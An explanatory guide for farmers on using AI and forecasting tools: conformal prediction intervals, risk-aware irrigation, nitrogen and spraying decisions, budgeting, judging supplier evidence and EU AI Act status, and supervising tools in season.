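A farmer whose tool gives no range can build one with split conformal prediction. The method turns past forecast errors into a prediction interval without assuming the errors are normally distributed. It works with any model, including one whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

1. Take the tool's forecasts for n held-out years and calculate each absolute error, which is the size of the miss regardless of direction.
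2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, multiply n + 1 by 0.9 and round up to a whole number, k.
4. Add the kth smallest error to the new forecast to get the upper limit, and subtract it to get the lower limit.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short proof. Suppose the coming year is no different in kind from the n past ones. Its error then has the same chance of taking any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors, from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no bigger than the kth smallest past error is therefore:

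k ÷ (n + 1)

With 19 held-out years, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the chance is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%. Suppose the example farm had 19 such errors, in t/ha:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, **1.6**, 2.4

The 18th value is 1.6 t/ha, so the interval around a forecast of 8.5 t/ha runs from 6.9 to 10.1 t/ha. At 6.9 t/ha and £200 a tonne, the farm would be £54,000 short after repayments.

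With nine years, k is 9 and the interval uses the largest error, so one freak season can set the width. With eight years, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9, but there are only eight errors. Using the largest of them gives only 8 ÷ 9 = 89% coverage, so 90% can't be guaranteed with any finite interval. The example farm's real record has five errors, the largest of them 1.4 t/ha, which supports at most 83% coverage, with a range of 7.1 to 9.9 t/ha.

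The 90% is also an average over all the sets of past years that the farm might have had. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much coverage varies from one set to another. With 19 years, it implies that true coverage will usually be between 77% and 98%. They suggest using about 1,000 past cases to keep coverage between 88% and 92%, but no farm has 1,000 years of yield records.

A farmer who worries only about poor harvests can rank the overestimates (forecast minus harvest) instead of the absolute errors. Subtracting the kth smallest overestimate from the forecast gives a lower limit that the harvest should reach in nine years out of ten.

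### When the coming season is unlike the past

The proof requires the years to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. A changing climate, a new variety or a drought worse than any on record can break that condition. Gupta and colleagues' yield models, for example, made larger errors in the 2012 drought than in the ordinary year that followed, so an interval based on ordinary years would have been too narrow for the drought.

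Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show this happening with Australian electricity use, where the coverage of 90% intervals stayed far below 90% for a long stretch. They also prove a limit on how much coverage such changes can cost:

lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) ÷ (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is a past year's weight, from 0 to 1. Each d measures how much the probabilities would change if that year swapped places with the coming one, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If all 19 years have a weight of 1 and a d of 0.05, coverage falls by at most 0.95 ÷ 20, or about five percentage points.

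Nobody can measure d for a season that hasn't happened, but the formula shows why it helps to give less weight to years unlike the coming one. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink with age, but a farm has few years of records. If each year counts 10% less than the year after it, 19 years have a combined weight of 7.8, and a finite 90% interval needs at least 9. A discount of 5% a year gives 11.8, which is enough.

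Conformal intervals can remain reliable in later years when forecast errors stay similar. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes 90% intervals based on temperature forecasts from 2017 and 2018 and tested on the next three years. At lead times of up to ten days, the intervals contained the actual temperature across at least 85% of the area in at least 98% of forecasts, and across at least 80% of the area in all of them. Average forecast errors changed little between the two periods, which probably explains the result.

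Droughts are harder to capture in a forecast range. *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Drought Forecasting* (2026) tested lower limits that a neural network had learned from the historical record. In France, seven of eight droughts fell below those limits. Limits that drew on many climate simulations did better in most regions but still missed half the droughts in the Alps. Some misses are unavoidable, because a 10% lower limit should fail one time in ten and those failures will tend to be droughts, but missing seven of eight is still a poor result for anyone budgeting for dry years.

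Prediction intervals can have the stated coverage overall and still miss the outcomes that matter most. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups, one with 90% of the cases and the other with 10%. If the intervals always contain the true value for the large group and never for the small one, overall coverage is 90%. Similarly, yield intervals could be right in every ordinary year and wrong in every drought, yet still look well calibrated.

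*Nine Coupled Irrigation–Agronomic Treatments for Water-Saving Rice Production on Albic Soil* reports 95% intervals that contained 24 of 27 yields. The intervals missed all three yields from one treatment. A farmer should therefore check separately how often a tool's intervals contained the actual yield in dry and poor years, even if there are only two or three such years.

### Acting on the lower limit

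Scariolo (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support*, tested whether a forecast interval leads to better decisions than a single forecast. The study used three years of hourly soil moisture readings from a station in Calabria, southern Italy. A simple water-balance formula forecast the moisture 30 cm down, and a random forest corrected its errors. The baseline was persistence, which assumes the soil will stay as wet as it is now.

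The model's error was 27% smaller than the baseline's for forecasts three hours ahead, 9% smaller for a day ahead and 1% smaller for a week ahead. Much of this decline in the model's advantage seems to come from rain that fell after the forecast was made. When Scariolo gave the model the actual future rainfall, its error a day ahead was 33% smaller than the baseline's, instead of 9%.

Scariolo then compared three rules for when to irrigate, using forecasts a day ahead. The first was to irrigate once the soil was already drier than a set threshold, the second when the forecast was below the threshold, and the third when the lower limit of the forecast's 90% interval was below it. In the table, detection is the share of threshold crossings caught in the hours when the soil was drying and close to the threshold. Precision is the share of all alarms that were right.

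| Rule | Crossings detected | Precision | Notional water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current moisture | 90.5% | 97.5% | Baseline |
| Single forecast | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.4% higher |
| Lower limit of the interval | 100% | 95.0% | 3.7% higher |

Most of the improvement came from having a forecast at all. Over the whole test, moving from the single forecast to the lower limit caught nine more hours of dry soil and added 43 hours of alarms. By the cost-loss rule, this change is worthwhile only if missing a crossing costs at least about five times as much as irrigating. However, the hours are not independent, because many of them can come from one dry spell.

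As Scariolo points out, the perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a wide enough interval will always reach below the threshold. A week ahead, the interval rule gave an alarm in every hour when the soil was close to the threshold, and its precision fell to 70%. At three days and beyond, the single forecast caught fewer crossings than the rule that used no forecast.

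The intervals covered less than the intended 90% of readings. Split conformal intervals covered 82.6% overall and only 74.4% in wet conditions, because they had the same width in all weather. Scariolo also tried a version in which a model predicts a low and a high value for current conditions, and past errors determine how much to widen that range. It covered 87.5% overall and 86.4% in wet conditions, with narrower intervals on average. The test ran from December to May at one station, nobody irrigated the land, and the water figures were calculated, so the study provides little evidence about yields or summer irrigation.

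#### Nitrogen

Using the lower limit of the forecast interval may not change the best fertiliser rate. If the interval extends 1.6 t/ha below the forecast at every nitrogen rate, each extra kilogram of nitrogen still adds the same yield, so the example farm's best rate is still 219 kg/ha. The best rate can change only if the interval extends further below the forecast at some rates than at others.

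Khan, Junaid and colleagues (2026), in *Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture*, chose the nitrogen rate with the highest lower limit on profit. Compared with choosing the highest expected profit, this reduced average nitrogen use by 8%, average profit by 3%, and the variation in profits. Their system gave no recommendation in 18% of cases, where the uncertainty was too great or the rates were too close to separate. A farmer could fall back on standard advice in those cases. But the data came from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and the researchers calculated the profits without running field trials.

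#### Weed spraying

*Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (Melki, Bombrun and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a sprayer that photographs the ground and sprays only where it finds weeds. A neural network classified each image as weed, bare ground or one of four crops. Without conformal prediction, the network found 82% of the weeds.

The researchers then used labelled images to set a cut-off for each class, so that the network gave a set of plausible classes instead of a single answer. They set the weed cut-off using only images of weeds, so that the 90% target applied specifically to weeds. The sprayer would spray whenever "weed" was in the set. On images from the same farms as the training data, this rule caught 90% of the weeds while spraying 60% less than blanket treatment. About 37% of the sprayed images contained no weed.

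On ten new farms, the rule caught 90% of the weeds on average, but individual farms ranged from 78% to 94%, and three were below 90%. Melki and colleagues present this as evidence that the guarantee carries over to new farms. For a farmer buying one sprayer, the range matters more than the average, since on the worst farm the sprayer would have missed more than a fifth of the weeds. The researchers used photographs and did not spray any fields. Some of them work for Exxact Robotics, a sprayer manufacturer.

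Weed detection is much easier to check than a yield interval, because one field supplies thousands of cases in a day. The farmer can mark out some squares before spraying, count the weeds, and see how many the sprayer missed.

### Yield and price together

Income depends on price as well as yield, and adding price uncertainty widens the range considerably. A standard deviation of 1.0 t/ha is about 12% of the forecast yield. Suppose the price has a standard deviation of 15%. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation of income is roughly:

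√(12² + 15²) = 19%

The example farm's chance of not covering its costs then rises from 16% to about 27%.

Yield and price are often related, because a crop failure across a region can raise prices. If we assume a correlation of −0.3, so that low yields tend to come with high prices, the standard deviation of income falls to 16% and the chance of not covering costs falls to about 24%. This protection is unreliable because it depends on other farms also having a bad year and on harvests abroad. *UK farmers face double blow on grain supplies and yields* (James, 2026) reported in August that poor British yields had coincided with disrupted supplies from major exporting countries, which may have added to that summer's price rise.

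A few scenarios show these combinations more clearly than a single probability. In the table, the poor yield of 7.5 t/ha is 12% below the forecast. FarmingUK's *UK wheat yields slump 12% as harvest nears finish* (2026) reported the same percentage shortfall from the British average. Prices move by £30, or 15%, in either direction. The last row is a stress test that combines a yield a third below the forecast with a low price. It is a deliberately severe case, which the farmer examines without estimating its probability.

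| Scenario | Yield, t/ha | Price, £/t | Cash left per hectare, nothing sold forward | Cash left per hectare, 5 t/ha sold forward at £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | 8.5 | 200 | £50 | £50 |
| Good harvests everywhere | 9.5 | 170 | −£35 | £115 |
| Normal harvest here, large ones abroad | 8.5 | 170 | −£205 | −£55 |
| Poor harvest across the region | 7.5 | 230 | £75 | −£75 |
| Poor harvest on this farm only | 7.5 | 200 | −£150 | −£150 |
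| Stress test | 5.7 | 170 | −£681 | −£531 |

The farm does better in a low-yield year that raises prices than in a high-yield year that lowers them. Ranking the two scenarios by yield forecast alone would have reversed their order.

#### Borrowing

A reserve of £41,000, or £205 a hectare, would cover every scenario except the stress test. It makes sense to agree an overdraft of that size before sowing, when there is no bad news to affect the lender's decision, and to put off the £8,000 machine until the farm has the reserve.

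In the stress test, the farm is £136,200 short, and deferring a year's loan repayments would cover only £30,000 of that. A farmer who could not raise the rest has a reason to reduce fixed commitments, perhaps by renting less land or sharing machinery, even if the ordinary budget shows a profit.

#### Forward sales

Selling 5 t/ha forward helps in all three low-price scenarios and hurts in the regional crop failure. The choice therefore depends on whether the farm is more exposed to a fall in price or to a poor regional harvest.

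The interval also helps the farm decide how much to sell before harvest. With a standard deviation of 1.0 t/ha, a farm that sells 7 t/ha has a 7% chance of harvesting less than it sold, and one that sells 6 t/ha has a 0.6% chance. If the farm sells 5 t/ha, even the stress-test harvest would fill the contract.

#### Insurance

Suppose an insurer offered to pay £200 for every tonne by which the farm's yield fell below 7 t/ha. The policy would pay £260 a hectare in the stress test. Its average annual payout would be about £6 a hectare with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 4p a hectare with a standard deviation of 0.5.

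A premium of £15 would therefore cost more than the policy returned on average in either case. It could still be worth paying if one failed harvest would otherwise force the farmer to sell land. But the premium would take nearly a third of the £50 surplus, and the policy's value depends on how often very poor harvests occur, which is hardest to estimate from a short record of forecast errors. A policy that paid out when the regional average yield was low would pay nothing if only one farm's crop failed, and would pay in the years when higher prices were most likely to have made up some of the loss.

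## Judging a supplier's evidence, standards and certificates

The example farm needs a reserve of £16,000 or £41,000, depending on how far the tool's forecasts usually miss. Five harvests are too few for the farmer to tell which amount is right. The supplier may hold hundreds of past forecasts, but it also wants to sell subscriptions, so buyers, lenders and advisers need to know what evidence to ask for and how much each piece proves.

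Certificates are easy to misread because most have little to do with the quality of advice. A company can have excellent procedures, or a robot that reliably stops for people, and still sell poor nitrogen recommendations.

### What a supplier's answers prove

Suppose a supplier advertises yield forecasts that are "92% accurate", meaning an average error of 8% of the yield. On the example farm that is about 0.7 t/ha, nearly three times the farm's margin of 0.25 t/ha. The free five-year average was also 92% accurate over the farm's last five harvests, so the buyer needs to know how accurate that average was for the harvests the supplier tested on. The supplier should also give the error for each season and region separately, because fields tested in the same year share that year's weather.

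For a recommended rate, the figure to ask for is how much less profit it makes than the most profitable rate. The supplier can calculate this only from trials that tested several rates in the same field.

A supplier should also be able to name the crops, soils and growth stages for which its tool performs badly. If it claims there are none, it probably hasn't looked for them. It should give dates for its data sources, especially prices and pesticide labels. An adviser might ask whether the supplier earns more when the recommended amount is higher, as a fertiliser merchant would.

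Test results apply only to the version tested. A buyer can ask for written notice before the model changes, along with both versions' results on the same test. That test should include some fresh cases, in case the developer has tuned the new version to the earlier cases.

The buyer should ask who ran the test and who paid for it. A trial funded by the supplier can still be useful, and few others have a reason to fund one. It matters more who chose the sites, who held the raw yield data and whether the tester was free to publish a poor result.

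Even honest trials can mislead if the supplier publicises only the best ones. Suppose the supplier tests a useless tool in 20 strip trials, each with a standard error of 0.15 t/ha. By chance alone, the best five would show an average gain of about 0.18 t/ha, or £36 a hectare. The buyer therefore needs the number of trials and the average across all of them.

A lender can ask for less evidence. The nitrogen tests matter little to it, but the yield errors in the worst years show whether the farm could still repay its loan. A supplier can provide those error figures without revealing how its model works.

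### Farm tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems classed as posing a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most farm advice tools seem to fall outside that group. A supplier can therefore truthfully say its tool complies with the Act without having tested the tool's advice.

One of the two ways a system can be high-risk is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives farming examples. Yield forecasting and irrigation optimisation built into a drone or robot would not normally count as safety components, but software that decides where to spray chemicals might, because it could endanger people nearby.

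The draft also excludes "purely financial loss" from the dangers that count, so a forecast would not become high-risk because it bankrupted a farm. Damage to property does count, so a machine that sprayed a neighbour's beans would be harder to classify. A chatbot that recommended the wrong herbicide could cause the same damage, but this route probably doesn't cover chatbots because they aren't normally part of a regulated machine.

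Since the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has narrowed the definition of a safety component. It took effect on 27 July. Under the new rules, software meant solely to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial comparison of the old and new rules, notes that such software can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

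The Omnibus also changed how farm robots are regulated. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. According to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace-safety rules, this removes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. Machinery law is now the main law covering the safety of a spraying robot's software, so the draft's spraying example is out of date on this point.

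A tool is otherwise high-risk only if its use is listed under one of eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list is exhaustive and doesn't include farming. It covers water supply, but the European Commission limits that use to suppliers that a member state has designated as critical, which excludes an ordinary farm's irrigation.

A bank's software is more likely to be classed as high-risk than the farmer's. The list of high-risk systems includes those that judge the creditworthiness of individuals, and the draft counts sole traders as individuals. A system that scored a self-employed farmer's personal finances would therefore qualify, but one that used only the farm's business data or assessed a farming company would not.

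European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot unless that is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

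AI suppliers and businesses that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, whatever the level of risk. This smaller duty would apply to an EU farm whose employees use an AI adviser.

The example farm is in England, so the Act doesn't protect it directly. A supplier that also sells in the EU may have prepared documents under the Act, and an English customer can ask to see them.

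### What the main standards test

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, which an outside certification body can check are in place. A certificate is evidence that someone at the company is responsible for handling a reported fault, but not that the company's yield forecasts beat a five-year average. Each certificate also has a stated scope, which may not include the farm product.

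The EU's own standards don't help much more so far. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with it if the system meets the EU's official "harmonised" standards. European Parliament Research found that only one had come out by October 2026, and it too covers an organisation's quality management.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST doesn't certify products against it, so a claim that a tool is "NIST-certified" under the framework is a warning sign. The section on measurement is still useful to a buyer because it recommends that developers test a system in conditions like those of its intended use and document where the results may not hold. It sets no pass mark, but a supplier that follows it should have a test report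 to share.

The standards for automated farm machinery come closer to testing performance. ISO 18497, revised in 2024, covers the safety of partly automated and autonomous machines, including how they detect obstacles and how manufacturers should verify this. ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems. In Britain, BS 8646 is a code of practice for using autonomous machines on farms. These standards concern whether a machine can work without hurting anyone, so a sprayer could meet them all and still apply a badly chosen dose.

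### Independent tests

Tests of the advice itself are scattered, and each covers a narrow range of tools. American university extension services run some of the most useful. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's TAPS competition compares the profit from a season's decisions on shared land, and weed scientists at GROW have graded chatbots' answers.

A supplier can use public trial data to test a nitrogen tool without waiting for another harvest. *Performance and refinement of nitrogen fertilization tools* (2021) provides free downloads of the results from the 49 American maize trials that Ransom and colleagues used. A partnership between public researchers and industry ran the trials to a common design, with 16 nitrogen treatments, each repeated four times. The files include the soil, weather and yield measurements that a tool would need to make its recommendations.

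The documentation also lists the main faults in the data. At a Nebraska site, hail had left the previous soybean crop on the ground, where it released nitrogen for the maize. Floods washed nitrogen out of the Missouri sites in 2015. Someone applied an extra 45 kg/ha to every plot at a North Dakota site, and wind flattened maize at one in Iowa. A supplier that quotes results from these trials should explain how it handled those sites, since leaving out difficult ones can make a tool look better than it is.

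A supplier can train its model on public trial data, so it needs to confirm that it kept the trials used for testing out of training. Good results on American maize would be weak evidence about English wheat. Rothamsted's Broadbalk experiment is a closer match for that crop.

The Gates-funded AIEP project kept its 114 agronomist-checked questions unpublished because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without giving better advice. But outsiders can't inspect private questions, so they have to trust whoever holds them.

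The non-profit Digital Green is building a much larger set from more than 2.2 million farmers' queries. Collis and colleagues report that by April 2025 it had 5,000 checked question-answer pairs for Bihar, in English and Hindi, with other Indian states, African countries and Brazil to follow. Digital Green also trains models on checked answers like these. A score on this set would therefore be meaningful only if the test questions were kept out of training, and it would be more convincing if another organisation did the marking.

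Ag Data Transparent, an American non-profit data-seal scheme, reviews companies' contracts and their answers to questions about who owns, sees and sells a farm's data. Its seal can help a farmer decide whether to upload yield maps, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of any advice based on them.

### Guarantees and what they reveal

A supplier that will pay when its advice fails seems to be showing confidence. How much confidence depends on the terms.

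Suppose a nitrogen tool costs £5 a hectare, and the supplier refunds the fee if the advice doesn't pay. The supplier would still keep 60% of its fees if the advice failed on 40% of farms, so the offer is weak evidence that the advice works. The example farm would get back at most £1,000, while a 50 kg/ha error in the rate would cost it £8,000.

A promise to pay £50 a hectare if the advice failed would be more revealing. If it failed on one farm in ten, the payments would use up all the supplier's fees. A supplier offering those terms must expect to pay less often than that, but it may be relying on the small print to avoid paying.

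The most important term in the guarantee is how it measures failure. Suppose the tool is better than standard advice by the equivalent of 0.03 t/ha, and a strip trial compares them with a standard error of 0.15 t/ha. The tool would appear worse 42% of the time by chance. No supplier could afford to pay £50 a hectare that often for a tool that works.

The supplier might therefore pay only if the shortfall exceeded 0.3 t/ha. With a sound tool, the supplier would then pay in about one trial in 70. But with a tool that really lost 0.2 t/ha, or £40 a hectare, the supplier would pay in only a quarter of trials. A shortfall of 0.3 t/ha is worth £60 a hectare, so the supplier would pay nothing until the example farm had lost its whole £50 surplus.

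Some schemes have used such comparisons. In the BMP Challenge, which American Farmland Trust promoted in the United States, farmers cut fertiliser on most of a field and kept a check strip at their usual rate. The scheme compensated them if the lower rate earned less. Growers Edge, an American finance company, has offered warranties through farm suppliers that return part of the input cost if a farmer follows an agreed crop plan and the yield falls short. Both show that someone can insure a recommendation if it is specific enough to check, though neither guarantees an AI forecast.

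An insurer's backing is better evidence than the supplier's promise alone, because a second company has studied the risk and agreed to cover it. The backing also matters after a drought, when many customers might claim at once and a small supplier could fail. But an insurer can profit from a poor tool by charging enough or capping the payments. Before counting a guarantee as evidence, a buyer should check what triggers a payment, the cap, the excluded weather and the records required, and ask how many past customers claimed and how many the supplier paid.

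### The case for and against compulsory certification

Farmers can't check most of a supplier's claims alone. A farmer would need about 1,400 pairs of strips to confirm a typical gain from better nitrogen advice, but a public tester could do the work once for everyone. Wei and colleagues conclude that AI in irrigation has developed faster than legal and institutional regulation.

Many farmers also doubt decision-support tools. Joosse describes a survey of 312 South Dakota maize and soybean growers that grouped them by their worries about cost, knowledge, data security and confidence in the tools. The researchers classed 70% as "apprehensive adopters" and 22% as averse to the risks on all four counts. Only 2% were broadly trusting. The growers responded to statements about the tools rather than certification, so the results don't show that certification would reassure them.

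Small suppliers would bear the highest certification cost per hectare. Suppose certification cost £100,000. A supplier whose customers farm 200,000 hectares could recover that at 50p a hectare, but one serving 20 farms the size of the example farm would have to charge £25. If every new version needed another certificate, small suppliers might stop improving their tools or leave the market, and farmers with unusual crops could lose the only tool made for them.

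A supplier may also release several versions of a tool before one field trial reaches harvest. The AIEP teams built separate programs to sort farmers' questions, and Collis and colleagues now expect newer language models to make those programs obsolete. A certificate based on last year's trial might apply to software the supplier no longer sells.

The EU asked for its AI standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU admits that late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Opponents of such requirements can point to this burden, but supporters can reply that it came largely from asking firms to comply before the standards existed. The Omnibus addressed this partly by simplifying paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

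Testing on stored cases would answer much of the objection about speed. A supplier could test each new version within hours on a private set of label questions or past trials, and repeat field trials only after a major change. Someone would still have to pay to keep the cases secret and current. Collis and colleagues warn that funders often underestimate the continuing cost of maintaining shared resources like these.

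The case for compulsory testing is strongest for pesticide advice, because a mistake can destroy a crop and the label provides a clear answer to test against. The case is much weaker for tools that make fine adjustments to nitrogen, because small errors cost little and farmers can use free standard advice instead. Requiring suppliers of those tools to publish test results in a common format would give buyers most of the benefit of compulsory testing at a much lower cost.

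### An evidence request

A farmer, lender or adviser can send these questions to a supplier. The first four apply to any tool, including one that only makes small changes to a nitrogen rate. If the supplier can't answer them, the free alternative is the safer choice.

1. Which crops, regions and growth stages is the tool for, and where does it perform badly?
2. Which free alternative did you compare it with, and what was the difference in pounds per hectare?
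3. Where do your weather, price and product data come from, and how old can they be?
4. How will you tell customers about a change to the model?

Before borrowing, selling grain forward or changing a season's spending, the buyer should also ask the next five questions. The answers should include the files an adviser needs to recalculate the main figures.

5. What did the tool forecast or recommend in at least five held-out years, using only the information available at that point in the season?
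6. How large was the error in each year and region, including the worst?
7. For an input rate, how much profit did the advice forgo in trials with several rates, at both low and high price ratios?
8. For a range or probability, how often did the outcome match what you stated?
9. How many trials have you run, what was the average result across all of them, who ran them and who paid?

The last four questions are for tools that could destroy a crop or spend money without approval. Even good answers don't replace checking the label or approving a payment.

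10. Which outside body tested the current version, on cases you had not seen, and how many serious errors did it find?
11. What harmful mistakes have customers reported in the past year, and what did you change?
12. Can we keep the tested version until the end of the season?
13. If the advice fails, what exactly triggers a payment, what is the most you will pay, and which insurer stands behind it?

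## Supervising the tool during the season

A supplier's evidence describes how a tool performed in the past, but during the season a sensor may fail, the weather may fall outside the range of the training data, or the supplier may release a new version. The farmer may also start to trust the tool too much or too little. Supervision has to catch these problems while there is still time to change a decision.

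### Dividing the work

Dairy farmers have used automatic alerts for years. *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* describes nine German dairy farms in 2025. Seven relied mainly on sensor alerts to find mastitis, an udder infection, and all nine confirmed cases by a second method, most often a quick test of the milk. The sensors monitor every cow all day, which no person could do, and a person examines the few cows they flag.

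A similar division would suit the example wheat farm:

| Job | What the tool does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the crop | Flags fields that have lost greenness | Walks the field before spending money on it |
| Setting nitrogen rates | Calculates a rate for each field | Approves any rate more than 30 kg/ha from the standard advice |
| Controlling disease | Estimates the chance of damage | Inspects the leaves, reads the label and decides |
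| Selling grain forward | Works out how much grain is still unsold | Chooses the tonnage and signs the contract |

Writing this down before spring helps, especially if several people use the tool, because each may assume someone else has checked its output.

### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool gave no warning. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice because it comes from software, even when it is better than the alternative. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises the research on both. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed human judgement. Later studies found that, under some conditions, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

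A short run of results can lead a farmer to trust a tool too much or drop it too soon. A tool that gives bad advice one time in ten still has about a 35% chance of giving ten good recommendations in a row. And even if a tool's 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent forecasts will miss its range, so a farmer who drops tools after their first miss would drop most good tools within 20 forecasts.

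In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and from the general public both failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time, and they followed incorrect advice significantly less often. The researchers counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, so the figure may include people who simply trusted their own answer. They also didn't test whether people miss problems when a tool gives no warning, which may be the more common danger on a farm.

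#### What farmers and advisers say they want

Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, surveyed 250 German arable farmers about fungicide advice for wheat. Each farmer saw three pairs of offers, one from a human adviser and one from an AI tool. Each offer showed how often the source's past advice had improved the financial result (85%, 90% or 95% of the time), and the farmer chose how much to pay for it. The researchers told farmers that the offers were otherwise the same.

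Most farmers preferred the human adviser. A later paper on the study, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, estimates that for most farmers the AI would have to outperform the adviser by 11% to 30%, or cost 21% to 56% less. The performance figures show a strong preference but are a poor target for developers. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a tool that did 11% better would have to be right 99.9% of the time. The payments were also hypothetical, so the farmers lost nothing by favouring a person.

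Users seem more willing to accept advice when they have some control over it. The University of Vermont's *farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now* describes a choice experiment with more than 2,000 North American crop advisers. The advisers preferred tools that let them edit recommendations and check them in the field, and many chose an easier tool over a more accurate one that required more data collection. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also lists control over outputs among the remedies researchers have developed for algorithm aversion. But an edit can make good advice worse, so a farm needs to record its edits and check their results.

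In the MorganMyers survey, more farmers used AI tools regularly than trusted them. Only 24% fully or somewhat trusted the tools' recommendations for their business, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields*. Valley News Today's report of the same title adds that 62% of the 166 producers surveyed said results from real farms would increase their trust, while 30% said the same about being able to override the tool.

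#### What farmers do

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) ran experiments with Indian farmers, some with money at stake and some using a real service that gave rainfall forecasts by phone. Farmers trusted the forecasts less after a wrong one and used the service less often. Accurate forecasts at the start reduced this effect, so whether a farmer keeps using a good tool may depend partly on luck in the first few weeks.

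Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive monsoon forecasts, insurance or neither. Farmers who received forecasts changed their expectations and their farming, and their response depended on how the forecast compared with what they had expected.

Dairy studies show a different problem, in which farmers believe an alert but don't check it. *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* followed 1,171 cows on four Kentucky farms for a year. The system sent 24,012 alerts when cows ate, moved or lay down much less than usual. Farmers thought 55% of the alerts were true and doubted 8%, but they checked the cow after just 21%. They ignored more alerts as the year went on, and were more likely to check when they received 20 or fewer in a day.

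*Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) describes visits to seven Dutch farms with milking robots. Researchers examined every alert on the day's list and found that 60% involved no mastitis at all. The farmers had checked only 15 of the 421 alerts. They chose well, since ten of those 15 were clinical cases, compared with 39 of all 421. But they missed the other 29 clinical cases, 74% of the total. Checking every alert would have meant examining about 12 cows a day on each farm.

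Farmers' own accounts can hide this gap. In an online survey by Sorge, 68% of 47 Bavarian dairy farmers said they checked the robot's warning list twice a day, and the typical farmer spent five minutes a day on it. Reading the list takes much less time than examining the cows on it. Better evidence on crop advice may come from two registered trials of AI advisers. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages, and *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 Nigerian villages and measures fertiliser spending.

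### Sending advice through a person

One safeguard is to have an agronomist approve each recommendation before the farmer sees it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, built a system that does this for pest control in Ghana.

1. A farmer reports a pest through a phone app.
2. A program searches a database of registered pesticides for ones that suit the crop and its growth stage.
3. A language model drafts advice using the results.
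4. An automatic check compares the draft's product, dose and growth stage with the database.
5. A government extension officer approves or edits the draft, and the system stores the approved advice for similar cases.

The researchers first tested the software on 1,240 simulated reports. The language model alone followed all the pesticide rules in 62% of cases. Searching ordinary documents raised this to 71%, and searching the pesticide database raised it to 83%. The full system reached 94%, but about 74 of its recommendations still broke at least one rule. Another language model marked the recommendations, so these figures are less certain than an agronomist's would be.

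Officers then reviewed 135 drafts during training sessions. They accepted 116 (86%) without substantive changes and corrected 19. Sixteen of the corrections concerned the choice or dose of pesticide, and some of these added a local brand name or an exact dilution. The officers were therefore reading at least some drafts closely.

But the test can't measure how many mistakes the officers missed, because Li and colleagues counted a draft as correct if an officer accepted it. An officer who approved every draft without reading it would make the system look 100% accurate. The researchers also used the officers' decisions to validate the language model that marked the simulated cases, so both tests could miss errors that officers tend to miss.

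The survey only asked officers how far they agreed that they had noticed mistakes or mismatches with local guidelines, so their answers probably don't measure how many drafts were wrong. The paper reports that officers noticed these problems in "nearly half of the cases". If nearly half the drafts did have such problems, a 14% correction rate would be worryingly low.

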